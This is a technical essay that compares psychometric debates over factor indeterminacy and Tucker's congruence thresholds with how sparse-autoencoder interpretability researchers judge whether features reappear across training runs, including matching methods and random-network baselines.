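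Guttman's 1955 paper revived the debate only briefly. Peter Schönemann reopened it in the early 1970s, and this time it drew a direct reply. McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, argued that a factor is "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate". On this view there is one factor, whose values we don't know, and Guttman measured the wrong thing. For the five tests in the table, McDonald would report how well the tests predict the true factor (a correlation of 0.79), whereas Guttman would report that two candidates for the factor might correlate at only 0.25. Both numbers follow from the same algebra, but McDonald's makes the indeterminacy look much less serious.

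In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew put a similar view in terms of probability. Given a child's scores, her standing on the factor has a distribution centred on x̂, and the analyst should report its spread. Peeters agrees that the spread matters but denies that reporting it settles the issue, because x̂ still lacks the properties that the model gives the factor. Michael Maraun took the opposite view from Bartholomew in the lead article of a 1996 special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He argued that every variable that satisfies the model's equations is a common factor, because the equations are the only test of whether a variable is one. One reply was that this reasoning would also force psychologists to discard almost all their methods of measurement. That may be true, but it doesn't identify an error in Maraun's argument.

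Whether only one set of candidate scores is correct depends on whether the factor has a definition apart from the model. In Steiger's house-fire example, the factor is the size of the fire, which exists whether or not anyone records it, so only one candidate is correct and McDonald's reading fits. General ability is a harder case because Spearman knew it only through the correlations. If the equations alone define it, nothing makes one candidate the true g rather than another.

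### Whether more tests would settle it

McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, responds to this problem by defining a factor such as verbal ability as what an unlimited domain of items of one kind have in common. The whole domain would determine the factor uniquely. A real test contains only a small selection of those items, so it estimates the factor with some error.

He acknowledges that we may not know what qualifies an item for the domain, or may run out of items, as a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies would after nine. He suggests that Haydn's 104 symphonies might be close enough to an infinite domain. He also cites Guttman's conjecture that 10 to 15 variables would closely approximate one. That is about right for loadings of 0.8, where fifteen tests give a lowest correlation of 0.93, but with loadings of 0.5 the lowest correlation is only 0.67.

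The defenders' own mathematics raises a deeper difficulty. *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* (Mulaik and McDonald, 1978) shows that even adding an infinite series of tests that fit the original model does not determine a unique factor for the original tests. Each such series determines a factor, but different series may determine different ones.

The five tests with loadings of 0.5 show how this can happen. Two versions of their factor, A and B, correlate at only 0.25. If one psychologist writes an endless series of new tests that each load 0.5 on A, and another does the same for B, every new test correlates at 0.25 with each of the original five, as the one-factor model predicts. Each series completely determines its own factor, but the two factors still correlate at only 0.25. The disagreement would show up only if somebody gave both series to the same people.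 A test from one series would then correlate at about 0.06 with a test from the other, whereas a single factor would require 0.25.

To rule this out, the psychologists would have to agree in advance on which new tests belong to the domain. Steiger argues that the defenders can't do this without circular reasoning, because they assume the domain consists of tests that fit the factor they already have. In 1990 Stanley Mulaik, McDonald's co-author, described a series of studies that add new tests and check whether they fit the old factors. Steiger replies that even if they do, the latest study determines the factors only as well as its own tests allow. If they don't, the analyst can always blame the sample or say that the new tests came from the wrong domain. In practice, he expects new tests will almost certainly not fit the old factors.

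Steiger is right that future tests don't make the scores we have today any more determinate. But the check that Mulaik described is still informative, because new tests can fail it, as the two series would if somebody combined them. The check needs a rule for choosing the new tests that doesn't mention the factor, such as "vocabulary questions drawn at random from this dictionary". Many psychological concepts lack such a rule. Johnson imagines adding a test of finding one's way around a town to four tests of mentally rotating objects. The new factor may be the same ability or a broader spatial reasoning ability, and there may be no fact that decides which.

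Mathematicians and psychometricians have worked out more precisely when extra tests help determine factor scores. In *A Note on Sufficient Conditions that a Common Factor will be Determinate*, Mulaik proved that a factor becomes determinate as the number of variables grows without limit, under conditions that keep the factors distinct. In 2026 Peeters extended earlier results by Guttman to any factor model whose loadings are identified. The extension assumes that the number of factors stays finite, that each factor keeps a fixed share of the growing set of variables, and that the nonzero loadings, relative to each variable's noise, do not shrink toward zero. Under those conditions, the scores become fully determinate if and only if the number of variables grows without limit.

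The condition on fading loadings matters in practice because, McDonald suspects, test writers usually write their best items first. Suppose the first test has a loading of 0.5, and each later test contributes half as much to S as the one before. The contributions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 2/3, so R² never exceeds 0.4, however many tests we add.

The theorem also assumes that every new variable fits the same model, so the charge of circularity still stands. The theorem is most useful when the variables already exist. A researcher with thousands of measurements on each tissue sample can check the fit on all of them without having to imagine a domain. Peeters draws a similar conclusion and suggests that the factor model may not suit the traditional psychological survey.

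### Exact values in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's features have no arbitrary part, because the encoder computes each one exactly from the activation. In this they resemble the component models that Schönemann and Steiger proposed in 1976. A component is a weighted sum of the tests and therefore has definite scores. The price is that components can't account for the correlations in the way factors are supposed to. If we use x̂ as a component and remove it from the four tests, the leftovers of vocabulary and reading still have a covariance of about −0.15. SAEs make the same trade, since training doesn't require the parts of the reconstruction error to be uncorrelated. (Unlike a component, a feature isn't a plain weighted sum, because the encoder sets some values to zero.)

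Other autoencoders do have this problem. A variational autoencoder treats its hidden variables as random and returns a probability distribution for them instead of a single value. Sometimes that distribution is the same for every input, a failure known as posterior collapse. Peeters argues that this is the extreme form of factor indeterminacy. In the terms used here, R² is zero and the input gives no information about the hidden variable.

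The comparison with components also matters for how researchers label features. Steiger argues that, since x̂ is all we know about a factor, we should name it after the weights that produce x̂. Most analysts look at the loadings instead. In the example, the vocabulary loading is 1.6 times the puzzles loading, but the vocabulary weight is 3.3 times the puzzles weight. For an SAE feature, the decoder vector corresponds to the loadings and the encoder to the weights. A researcher who matches features by their decoder vectors alone would therefore miss differences in when the features are active, like those that Nelson and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

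It remains uncertain how closely an SAE feature tracks an underlying feature of the network, if there is one. For example, the network might use a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that is active on many tokens where the SAE feature with that label is zero. Similarly, *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) argues that indeterminacy does harm in psychology by blurring the link between a factor and the concept it is meant to represent.

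This gap has a different cause, though. Factor scores are uncertain because the tests don't contain enough information. If a network reads an underlying feature from a layer's activation, the information is already there, and the SAE has failed to extract it. A better encoder might therefore close the gap. The psychometricians' remedy of adding variables isn't available in the same way, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons.

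SAE researchers also have no formula for how well an SAE feature tracks an underlying one. When the factor model holds, psychologists can calculate R² from the loadings, so they know how uncertain a child's score is even though they can't know the exact score. SAE researchers can compare the two kinds of feature directly in artificial data, but in a language model they have only the SAE features.

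Guttman's bound still applies, because it holds for any two variables that each correlate at R with a third. Suppose features from two training runs both correlate at 0.8 with the same underlying feature across many tokens. They will correlate with each other at 0.64 if their errors are unrelated, but the correlation could be as low as 0.28 otherwise. To guarantee a correlation of 0.7 between the two runs, each feature would need to correlate with the underlying one at about 0.92. So a weak match between runs doesn't prove that either feature is spurious. Two SAEs can also make the same error, so a strong match doesn't prove that both features are accurate.

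## Congruence coefficients and thresholds for calling two features the same

Psychometricians usually measure the similarity of two factors with the congruence coefficient. SAE researchers use the same formula but call it cosine similarity. Psychologists generally agree that two factors with a coefficient below 0.80 are different, while SAE researchers often count two features as the same at 0.7 or above.

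### The coefficient as an angle

For two factors with loadings x and y on the same tests, the congruence coefficient is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

where each sum runs over the tests. According to Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948, but it became popular through Ledyard Tucker's work in 1951 and now bears Tucker's name. If we draw each list of loadings as an arrow with one coordinate per test, φ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. To get the SAE version, we replace the tests with neurons and the loadings with decoder vectors.

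The coefficient depends only on direction. Loadings of (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.25) have a congruence of exactly 1, although the second factor explains a quarter as much of the variance in each test. SAE decoder vectors usually have length one, and the cosine between them leaves out how strongly and how often each feature is active.

Thresholds that are close as coefficients can be far apart as angles. The last column below gives the squared coefficient, which is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other.

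| Coefficient | Angle | Share along the other vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% |
| 0.85 | 32° | 72% |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.40 | 66° | 16% |

At the usual SAE threshold, then, about half of a feature's decoder vector can point somewhere that its supposed counterpart does not.

### Thresholds from expert judgment

Psychologists have proposed congruence cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.95, mostly as rules of thumb. Significance tests haven't replaced them. Lovik and colleagues point out that coefficients below 0.80 can be statistically significant even when the factors are known to differ. By contrast, *Psychometric Properties of the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory–III* notes that a test for exact equality will reject any hypothesis that two factors are equal if the sample is large. Features from SAEs trained on billions of tokens would have little chance of passing such a test.

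In 2006, Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge set thresholds by asking people who use factor analysis how similar they found pairs of factors, then comparing the answers with the calculated congruence coefficients. Coefficients from 0.85 to 0.94 corresponded to fair similarity, and above 0.95 the two factors could count as equal. The study repeated and broadened unpublished work from 1977 by Haven and ten Berge, which had arrived at a cut-off of 0.85.

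This design ties the threshold to interpretation, which is mainly what psychologists use factors for. If experts would interpret two factors the same way, a difference of 15 degrees probably doesn't matter to them. But the experts were judging whether two factors look alike, and two artefacts can also look alike. Their standard also depends on the loadings they are used to seeing, so there is no strong reason to expect 0.95 to mark the same boundary for decoder vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries.

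### Where the SAE convention of 0.7 came from

Gerasimov and colleagues took their threshold of 0.7 from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). It goes back to Bussmann and Leask's 2024 forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They were asking a different question, which was what a larger SAE learns that a smaller one doesn't. They trained SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2, and added each feature of the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time.

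The reconstruction error should fall if the added feature carries new information. It rises if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the combined SAE then adds it twice and overshoots. Bussmann and Leask compared this change in error with the feature's highest cosine similarity to any decoder vector in the smaller SAE.

| Highest cosine | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
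| 0.7 or less | 628 features | 29 features |
| Above 0.7 | 281 features | 598 features |

The prediction is very good below the threshold, where 96% of the features reduced the error. Above it, almost a third still added something that the smaller SAE lacked. Bussmann and Leask said they chose 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily". It was near the point where most features switched from reducing the error to increasing it, and near 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, which is halfway between parallel and perpendicular. They also asked for more principled ways to compare features.

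When Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the switch came at about 0.4. The test therefore supports a threshold of 0.7 only for a particular set of GPT-2 SAEs. Other researchers have applied the 0.7 threshold to other models without repeating the test.

The test also measures redundancy, and a redundant feature need not be the same as any feature in the other dictionary. In the earlier example, the north-east vector is redundant if a dictionary already has the east and north vectors. Its cosine with each is 0.71, so at a threshold of 0.7 it counts as the same feature as both, although east and north are perpendicular. Leask and colleagues describe how this could happen in practice. A small SAE might have separate features for blue and square, while a larger SAE has a single feature for blue squares so that fewer features are active.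 If the blue and square vectors are perpendicular and contribute equally, the combined feature matches both at a threshold of 0.7.

A threshold of 0.95 would prevent this. By the same algebra as Guttman's bound, two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.95 with a third must have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81, with each other. At 0.7 the minimum is −0.02.

But a strict threshold would reject some features that have hardly changed. In another experiment, Bussmann and Leask combined features from several SAEs and retrained only the decoder. One feature's new decoder vector had a cosine of 0.73 with the original. The feature still promoted largely the same next words, and it was active on the same text because its encoder hadn't changed. So we can't tell from a cosine slightly above 0.7 alone whether one feature's decoder vector has shifted or two features have been mixed.

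Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on several SAE variants. A higher threshold always left fewer stable features, but the ranking of the variants stayed the same. Comparisons between variants are therefore safer than any single count of stable features.

### High congruence between opposite patterns

A high coefficient can also be misleading when all the numbers have the same sign. Suppose two factors have these loadings on tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and puzzles:

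first factor: (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4)
second factor: (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7)

The first is strongest on vocabulary and weakest on puzzles, and the second is the reverse. Their congruence is 1.16/1.26, or 0.92, which counts as fair similarity, but their correlation is −1.

The correlation is also a cosine, but it first subtracts each factor's average loading, which is 0.55 for both factors here. The congruence coefficient's numerator, 1.16, is the sum of 1.21 from the averages (4 × 0.55²) and −0.05 from the differences between the tests. Reversing the order gives the lowest possible value, so no ordering of these four loadings can produce a coefficient below 0.92. Lovik and colleagues cite a similar example from 1964, a list of positive loadings whose coefficient with any reordering of itself is at least 0.67.

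Using the correlation instead would understate the similarity, because it would make the two factors look like opposites even though both help on all four tests. A psychologist who only wanted to know whether a general ability had reappeared might reasonably accept 0.92 as a match, but one who wanted to tell verbal from spatial ability should not.

SAE features could have the same problem if all activations at a layer shared a large component and the decoder vectors included it, because any two features would then look alike. However, an SAE has a separate term for the shared component, the constant b in the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues found that these constants had pairwise cosines of at least 0.997 across their GPT-2 SAEs, and that swapping them between SAEs barely changed the error. Gerasimov and colleagues also normalised the activations by their mean and standard deviation before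 training.

The decoder vectors could still share a direction, but this would raise their cosines much only if their components along it were large. If every unit vector had a component of 0.3 along a common direction, two otherwise unrelated vectors would have a cosine of only 0.3² = 0.09. A cosine of 0.7 would require a component of about 0.84. There is no sign of components that large in the GPT-2 SAEs. Bussmann and Leask's larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and its highest cosine with any of the 768 vectors in the smaller SAE was 0.35. Strong inflation of the kind seen in mental tests therefore seems unlikely in these SAEs. For other SAEs, researchers can check by averaging the cosines of randomly chosen pairs of features. If the average is well above zero, they should remove the shared direction before matching.

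Lovik and colleagues were more concerned about signs. If one study reverses the scores of negatively worded questions and another does not, the coefficient can be very low even though the factors are the same. They therefore propose replacing each product xᵢyᵢ with its absolute value. This change should not carry over to SAEs, because it would give perpendicular vectors such as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) a coefficient of 1. It is also unnecessary for two SAEs trained on the same network, since both take the same neurons as input with the same signs.

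### Matching two dictionaries

A cosine compares two vectors, but a second run returns thousands of features in a different order, so researchers must first decide which features to compare. In nearest-neighbour matching, each feature in the first dictionary is paired with the most similar feature in the second, and several features may share a partner. One-to-one matching doesn't allow shared partners. Researchers usually find the best one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the sum of the cosines over all matched pairs.

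For instance, suppose feature A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has cosines of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. This lowers the average to 0.8 and leaves A1 unmatched with B1, its closest counterpart.

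In real SAEs of equal size, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching seems to matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours because the method takes less computation and gives a separate result for each feature. When they switched to one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found that most features had the same cosine under both methods. The choice matters more when the dictionaries differ in size, since a one-to-one matching between 768 and 1,536 features leaves half of the larger dictionary unmatched.

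Factor analysts face the same problem on a smaller scale. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping samples from a Belgian personality survey and extracted five factors from each. In 449 of the analyses, the factors came out in a different order than in the first analysis. When they matched each factor to the one with the highest congruence coefficient, a few factors were matched to the same partner, and another was left unmatched. Some correct pairs had coefficients as low as 0.47, and they concluded that no single cut-off would work for all their data.

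That result suggests that the best available partner can be the right one even when the coefficient is low. But choosing the best partner works in the survey because the same five factors are present in nearly every sample. In an SAE with 16,384 features, some may have no counterpart in the other run. The Hungarian algorithm will still assign them partners, so SAE researchers need a threshold or something that serves the same purpose.

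### What an average hides

To summarise a one-to-one matching, Song and colleagues use the same average as in their artificial test, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum is over n pairs of decoder vectors, chosen to make it as large as possible. Although its name refers to correlation, the MCC averages cosines, without subtracting any means. It also ignores signs, a convention from independent component analysis, an older method in which the sign of a component is arbitrary. Most SAE features can only be positive, so two features with opposite decoder vectors push the activation in opposite directions, but the MCC would count them as a perfect match.

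For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues reported an MCC of about 0.80. That average could mean that every pair of features has a cosine of 0.8, or that three-quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.2. Raising the matching threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 would reduce the share of features that match from 100% to zero in the first case, but leave it at 75% in the second. An auditor who wanted to reuse old labels would much prefer the second case, as long as she knew which features had matched.

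Real SAEs look more like the second case. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of matched features peaked at both a high and a low value. In the Pythia-160M SAEs of Song and colleagues, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs had cosines above 0.58, but 1,320 were below 0.34. The average also hides differences between common and rare features. The 33 most frequently active features had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest. A feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour could fail to reappear without noticeably changing the MCC.

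If there were two peaks with a wide gap between them, any threshold in the gap would give the same answer. It isn't clear that 0.7 lies in such a gap. Paulo and Belrose matched features once by decoder and once by encoder. The average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. A threshold of 0.7 is close to the first average, so it probably excludes a fair number of pairs on which both matchings agreed.

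### Decoder, encoder and activation similarity

Researchers can compare the encoders or activations of two features instead of their decoder vectors. Factor analysts have a similar but milder choice. They usually compare loadings, but *Psychometric Properties of the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory–III* mentions that they can also compare the correlations between tests and factors, which differ from the loadings when the factors are correlated.

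Bussmann and Leask compared decoders because an encoder has to detect its own feature and also avoid interference from others. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a dictionary has an east feature and a north-east feature. The east feature should be off when the activation points north-east, so its encoder might use the weights (1, −1), which give zero in that direction. In a dictionary without the north-east feature, the weights (1, 0) would work. The east feature has the same decoder vector in both dictionaries, but its two encoders have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

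Paulo and Belrose used a stricter criterion, counting a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same feature and both cosines were above 0.7. Encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated, so the extra condition mostly removed pairs that were doubtful on both measures.

Researchers compare activations by running both SAEs on the same text and taking the cosine between the two features' lists of values. This is slower than comparing decoders, but it shows directly whether the features respond to the same text. The problem with positive loadings doesn't arise here for features that are active on less than 1% of tokens, because subtracting the averages first would barely change the result. For two of the GPT-2 SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that decoder cosines predicted activation similarity with an R² of 0.87 among pairs with decoder cosines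 above 0.5. But this may not hold for other SAEs, since in Nelson and colleagues' runs on Pythia-160M, the active features agreed much less than the decoders did. Researchers who rely on decoders alone should at least check a sample of activations.

### Ratings of paired explanations

Song and colleagues ran the closest SAE counterpart to the 2006 study of expert judgment. They matched the features of two TopK SAEs and sorted the pairs by cosine similarity. An automated pipeline wrote an explanation for each feature from the text that activated it, and a language model rated how similar each pair's explanations were, from 1 to 10. Each rating below is an average over 20 pairs.

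| Decoder cosine | Pairs in this range | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The ratings rise with the cosine and double between the last two rows, which is good evidence that decoder cosines reflect some aspect of meaning. But the ratings don't show where the threshold should be, because 0.7 and 0.95 both fall in the last row. The overall average cosine is about 0.80, so the average in that row must be roughly 0.9. The row's rating of 8.28 therefore mostly describes pairs well above 0.7, and pairs between 0.6 and 0.8 could have much lower ratings.

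The language model also rated explanations, which can be similar even when the features are not. Two features that respond to different punctuation marks might both get the label "punctuation". The pipeline might also describe the same feature in two dissimilar ways.

Paulo and Belrose give the example of a pair with a cosine of 0.75, where both explanations were about percentage signs. In a pair with a cosine of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviations in legal citations, and the other had the explanation "Punctuation marks". These examples fit the ratings, but they are weak evidence because, for pairs below 0.7, Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose features with a good explanation in one run and a poor one in the other.

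### What a defensible threshold would need

Adopting the 0.95 threshold from psychometrics would make it harder for a mixture of features to pass as a match, but that threshold is based on judgments about other data. The method behind it is more useful. Researchers start with a decision they need to make and look for the coefficient at which they can safely make it.

An auditor might use the threshold to decide whether to reuse a feature's explanation from an earlier run. Paulo and Belrose tested explanations by giving a language model the explanation of a feature, along with 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, and measuring how well the model could tell the two sets apart. Researchers could apply the same test across runs by using one feature's explanation to predict when its match in another run is active. If they did this for narrow ranges of cosine similarity,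 such as 0.70 to 0.75, they could set the threshold where the first feature's explanation works nearly as well as the match's own. This would test activations as well as decoders, and researchers would not have to compare the wording of two explanations.

The threshold would need checking again for each model and type of SAE, since the original test gave 0.7 for one model and 0.4 for another. Rare features need their own check, because common ones would largely determine the result in a pooled sample. The threshold must also be higher than chance can produce, which is how *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* arrived at 0.75 for its factors. Researchers could look at the second-best match as well as the best to catch mixtures. A feature with cosines of 0.71 and 0.70 to two unrelated features is probably not the same as either, whereas one with cosines of 0.71 and 0.20 may be a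 single feature that has shifted.

No published threshold for SAE features has this kind of support yet. Until one does, a count of features matched at a cosine threshold of 0.7 is hard to interpret without the full distribution of cosines, or at least a second count at a stricter threshold such as 0.95.

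## How much agreement chance and flexible fitting produce

A matching procedure will find some agreement even between unrelated features. To interpret a score, researchers need a null baseline, the score that the same analysis gives when there is nothing real to find. Each baseline rules out only some explanations for agreement. A baseline of random vectors, for example, shows how much agreement chance produces, but not whether two SAEs agree because they started from the same weights.

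A demonstration from the 1960s shows why a baseline is needed. It used random numbers set out as ratings that 50 employees had given their supervisors on 20 traits. Nine factors accounted for 71% of the variance, they were easy to name, and earlier studies seemed to support them.

### Chance congruence between factors

Suppose two studies each extract five factors from the same 20 tests, and all the loadings are random. The expected congruence between the two sets of factors depends on how freely the analyst may match them.

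| What the analyst may do | Typical congruence by chance |
|---|---|
| Pick the closest of the other study's five factors | 0.34 |
| Combine the other study's five factors in any proportions | 0.50 |
| Combine the factors of both studies and keep the best pair | 0.78 |

In the first row, cosines between random lists of 20 numbers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the analyst takes the largest of five, reversing signs where that helps. In the second row, the five factors span five of the 20 dimensions, so they capture on average a quarter of a random vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. The figure in the third row is not far below 0.85, where the usual range for fair similarity begins. With 11 factors in each study, the analyst could always reach 1, because two 11-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space must share a direction.

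Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, measured chance congruence by simulation. They matched random factor patterns by a method of Tucker's that resembles multiple and canonical correlation. Multiple correlation optimizes the weights on one side, as in the second row, and canonical correlation optimizes them on both sides, as in the third. Their tables can help judge whether an observed coefficient is significant, but only in some cases. The results were regular enough to suggest that a general formula exists, but they did not find one.

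Random loadings drawn around zero can also be too easy a baseline, because mental tests tend to have positive loadings, which raise the congruence by themselves. Shuffling the real loadings would be a fairer baseline for such tests.

### Rotating the data toward a theory

The psychologist J. P. Guilford rejected Spearman's theory of a general ability and proposed a grid of separate abilities. Each combined an operation such as memory, a content such as symbols and a product such as relations. The grid had 120 cells at first and eventually 180, and his research group reported finding about 90 of the abilities.

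Much of the support came from Procrustes rotation, which takes its name from the bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs until they fitted his bed. The analyst writes down a target table G with the loadings that the theory predicts. F holds the loadings from the data, and the analyst looks for the rotation T that makes

‖FT − G‖²

as small as possible. Varimax also looks for zeros, but it accepts them anywhere, while Procrustes rotation looks for them where the theory puts them. The rotated loadings fit the correlations exactly as well as before, so the fit can't reveal that the theory is wrong.

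Rotating factors toward a target guarantees some agreement with it. With 50 tests and 15 factors, oblique rotation toward a target made of random numbers would give an average congruence of about √(15/50), or 0.55. In oblique rotation, each factor turns separately and the factors may end up correlated. Keeping the axes perpendicular lowers the average only to about 0.47.

In *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*, Horn and Knapp (1973) replaced Guilford's predictions with randomly generated theories and found that his data supported these about as well as his own. Guilford replied in 1974, and Horn and Knapp answered in "Thirty wrongs do not make a right". John Horn had earlier proposed parallel analysis, which also uses random data, in this case to decide how many factors to keep.

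Their result shows that this kind of support could not distinguish the theory from an arbitrary one, not that the theory is false. Distinguishing them requires a test that the theory could fail. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) reports such a test on seven of Guilford's data sets, comparing the correlations that a model implies with the observed ones. Versions with uncorrelated factors failed. When the factors could correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than one alternative. This is some evidence for his way of classifying the tests, but weaker evidence than if his model had fitted better than a large set of random theories. Few psychologists support the theory today.

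Procrustes rotation is still common, with good reason. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* explains that two groups with identical factor structures can show very different loadings, so researchers have to rotate one group's factors toward the other's before comparing them. In the earlier example with verbal and spatial tests, this would have undone the 45-degree turn and restored a perfect match. *On Great Ape Personality Structure* recommends orthogonal Procrustes rotation to avoid overfitting, then applies the usual congruence thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95.

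Those thresholds come from expert judgment and don't account for the agreement that rotation produces by itself. With five factors and 50 questions, rotating toward a random target would produce agreement of only about 0.27, but this figure grows with the number of factors. Researchers can measure the effect by rotating toward random targets too, and the same check works when rotating one neural network's activations onto another's.

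### Random directions in a large space

Two SAEs trained on the same network take the same neurons as input, so their features can be compared without rotation. The only remaining freedom is in choosing which feature of one SAE to match with each feature of the other. Even with 16,384 candidates, this choice produces little agreement by chance, because random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the best of 16,384 is typically about 0.14. The probability that even one pair from two random dictionaries reaches 0.7 is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰.

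Real decoder vectors don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If they occupied only about 450 dimensions, as the unstable features in GPT-2 seem to, the best random match would rise to 0.19. It would typically reach 0.7 only if the number of dimensions fell to about 24. Small artificial tests can have that few dimensions, but random matching can't explain a match at 0.7 in a full-sized SAE.

Two runs could also agree because they were trained on the same text. Commas, for example, are so common that an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by giving them their own feature, whether or not the network does anything interesting with them. Both runs could therefore learn a comma feature.

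### Networks that have learned nothing

Studying an untrained network is one way to isolate the effect of the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automated explanations of the features scored about as well as those for trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still produces similar activations each time the same word appears. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that responds only to that word, which makes the feature easy to explain.

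This baseline removes everything the network learned but keeps the text, the words' identities and the network's architecture. So a good explanation of a feature isn't proof that the network learned the corresponding concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues used the same baseline to test whether features reappear across training runs. They call it the dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. They repeated their SAE training on a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the same architecture and settings. On the trained GPT-2, 52% of features were stable at the usual threshold of 0.7. On the random one, the stable share was much smaller, and most features were unstable across a wide range of thresholds. Some SAEs trained on the random network still got high explanation scores.

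Reappearance therefore distinguishes the trained network from the random one, which explanation scores fail to do. In this setting at least, the text, the architecture and the SAE's training procedure were not enough to make most features reappear. An unstable feature can still respond to something specific, since the random network's features could be explained even though they seldom reappeared.

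However, training changes both a network's concepts and the geometry of its activations, for example by concentrating them in certain directions. The change in geometry alone might make features more stable. The baseline also doesn't show that any particular stable feature is more than a word detector, because a trained network may represent frequent words more distinctly than a random one does. Researchers could check for this by measuring how well the current token alone predicts when the feature is active.

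A network trained on a different task is a stricter baseline than an untrained one, because it has also been through training. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used such networks to study small models that solve physics equations. For each equation, they compared the trained models with five untrained networks and at least 15 networks trained on other equations. They counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the results from these comparison networks.

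For the Burgers equation, which describes shock waves, they used a linear formula to read the equation's diffusion term from the last hidden layer. The R² was 0.66 for the trained network and below 0.08 for 95% of the comparison networks. They then made five predictions about three new equations before training any networks on them, and all five held. The formula used the whole layer, so this is evidence about what the network represents but doesn't show that any one SAE feature captures the diffusion term.

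Patil and colleagues also explain why they did not just shuffle the data. Shuffling a physical quantity across positions destroys its smoothness, so real smooth quantities easily beat shuffled ones, as every concept they tried did. But even an untrained network computes many smooth functions. Shuffling a language feature's activations across tokens would cause a similar problem, because it would break up the topics and phrases that make neighbouring tokens alike.

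### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors keep their random initial values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
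- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder vector can move, but its cosine with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

They conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on standard measures. This is mostly true of the soft-frozen version. With about 160 active features per token, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type. For another SAE type, its explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.5 for guessing. It also matched or outperformed fully trained SAEs on an editing test, which checks whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

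The fully frozen versions lost more. Explained variance fell to 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder, and editing scores were 0.57–0.62 and 0.63, respectively, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary SAE. These results still support the claim that training the whole SAE improves reconstruction and editing over strict baselines, even though the random versions did better than one might expect.

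The soft-frozen version also leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions at this layer, so the best of 73,728 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only 0.09 with a given underlying feature. A soft-frozen vector could raise that to 0.6 or more. The good scores therefore don't show that random directions are enough, but they do show that letting decoder vectors move farther barely changes these measures.

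Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of explanations, because explanations describe when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. Freezing the encoder is a more informative test. Only about 30% of the features in the frozen-encoder SAE had explanation scores above 0.7, while the average score for the ordinary SAE was 0.90. Explanation scores therefore reflect something the encoder learned, but the results from random transformers suggest that what it learned may be a property of the text rather than the network.

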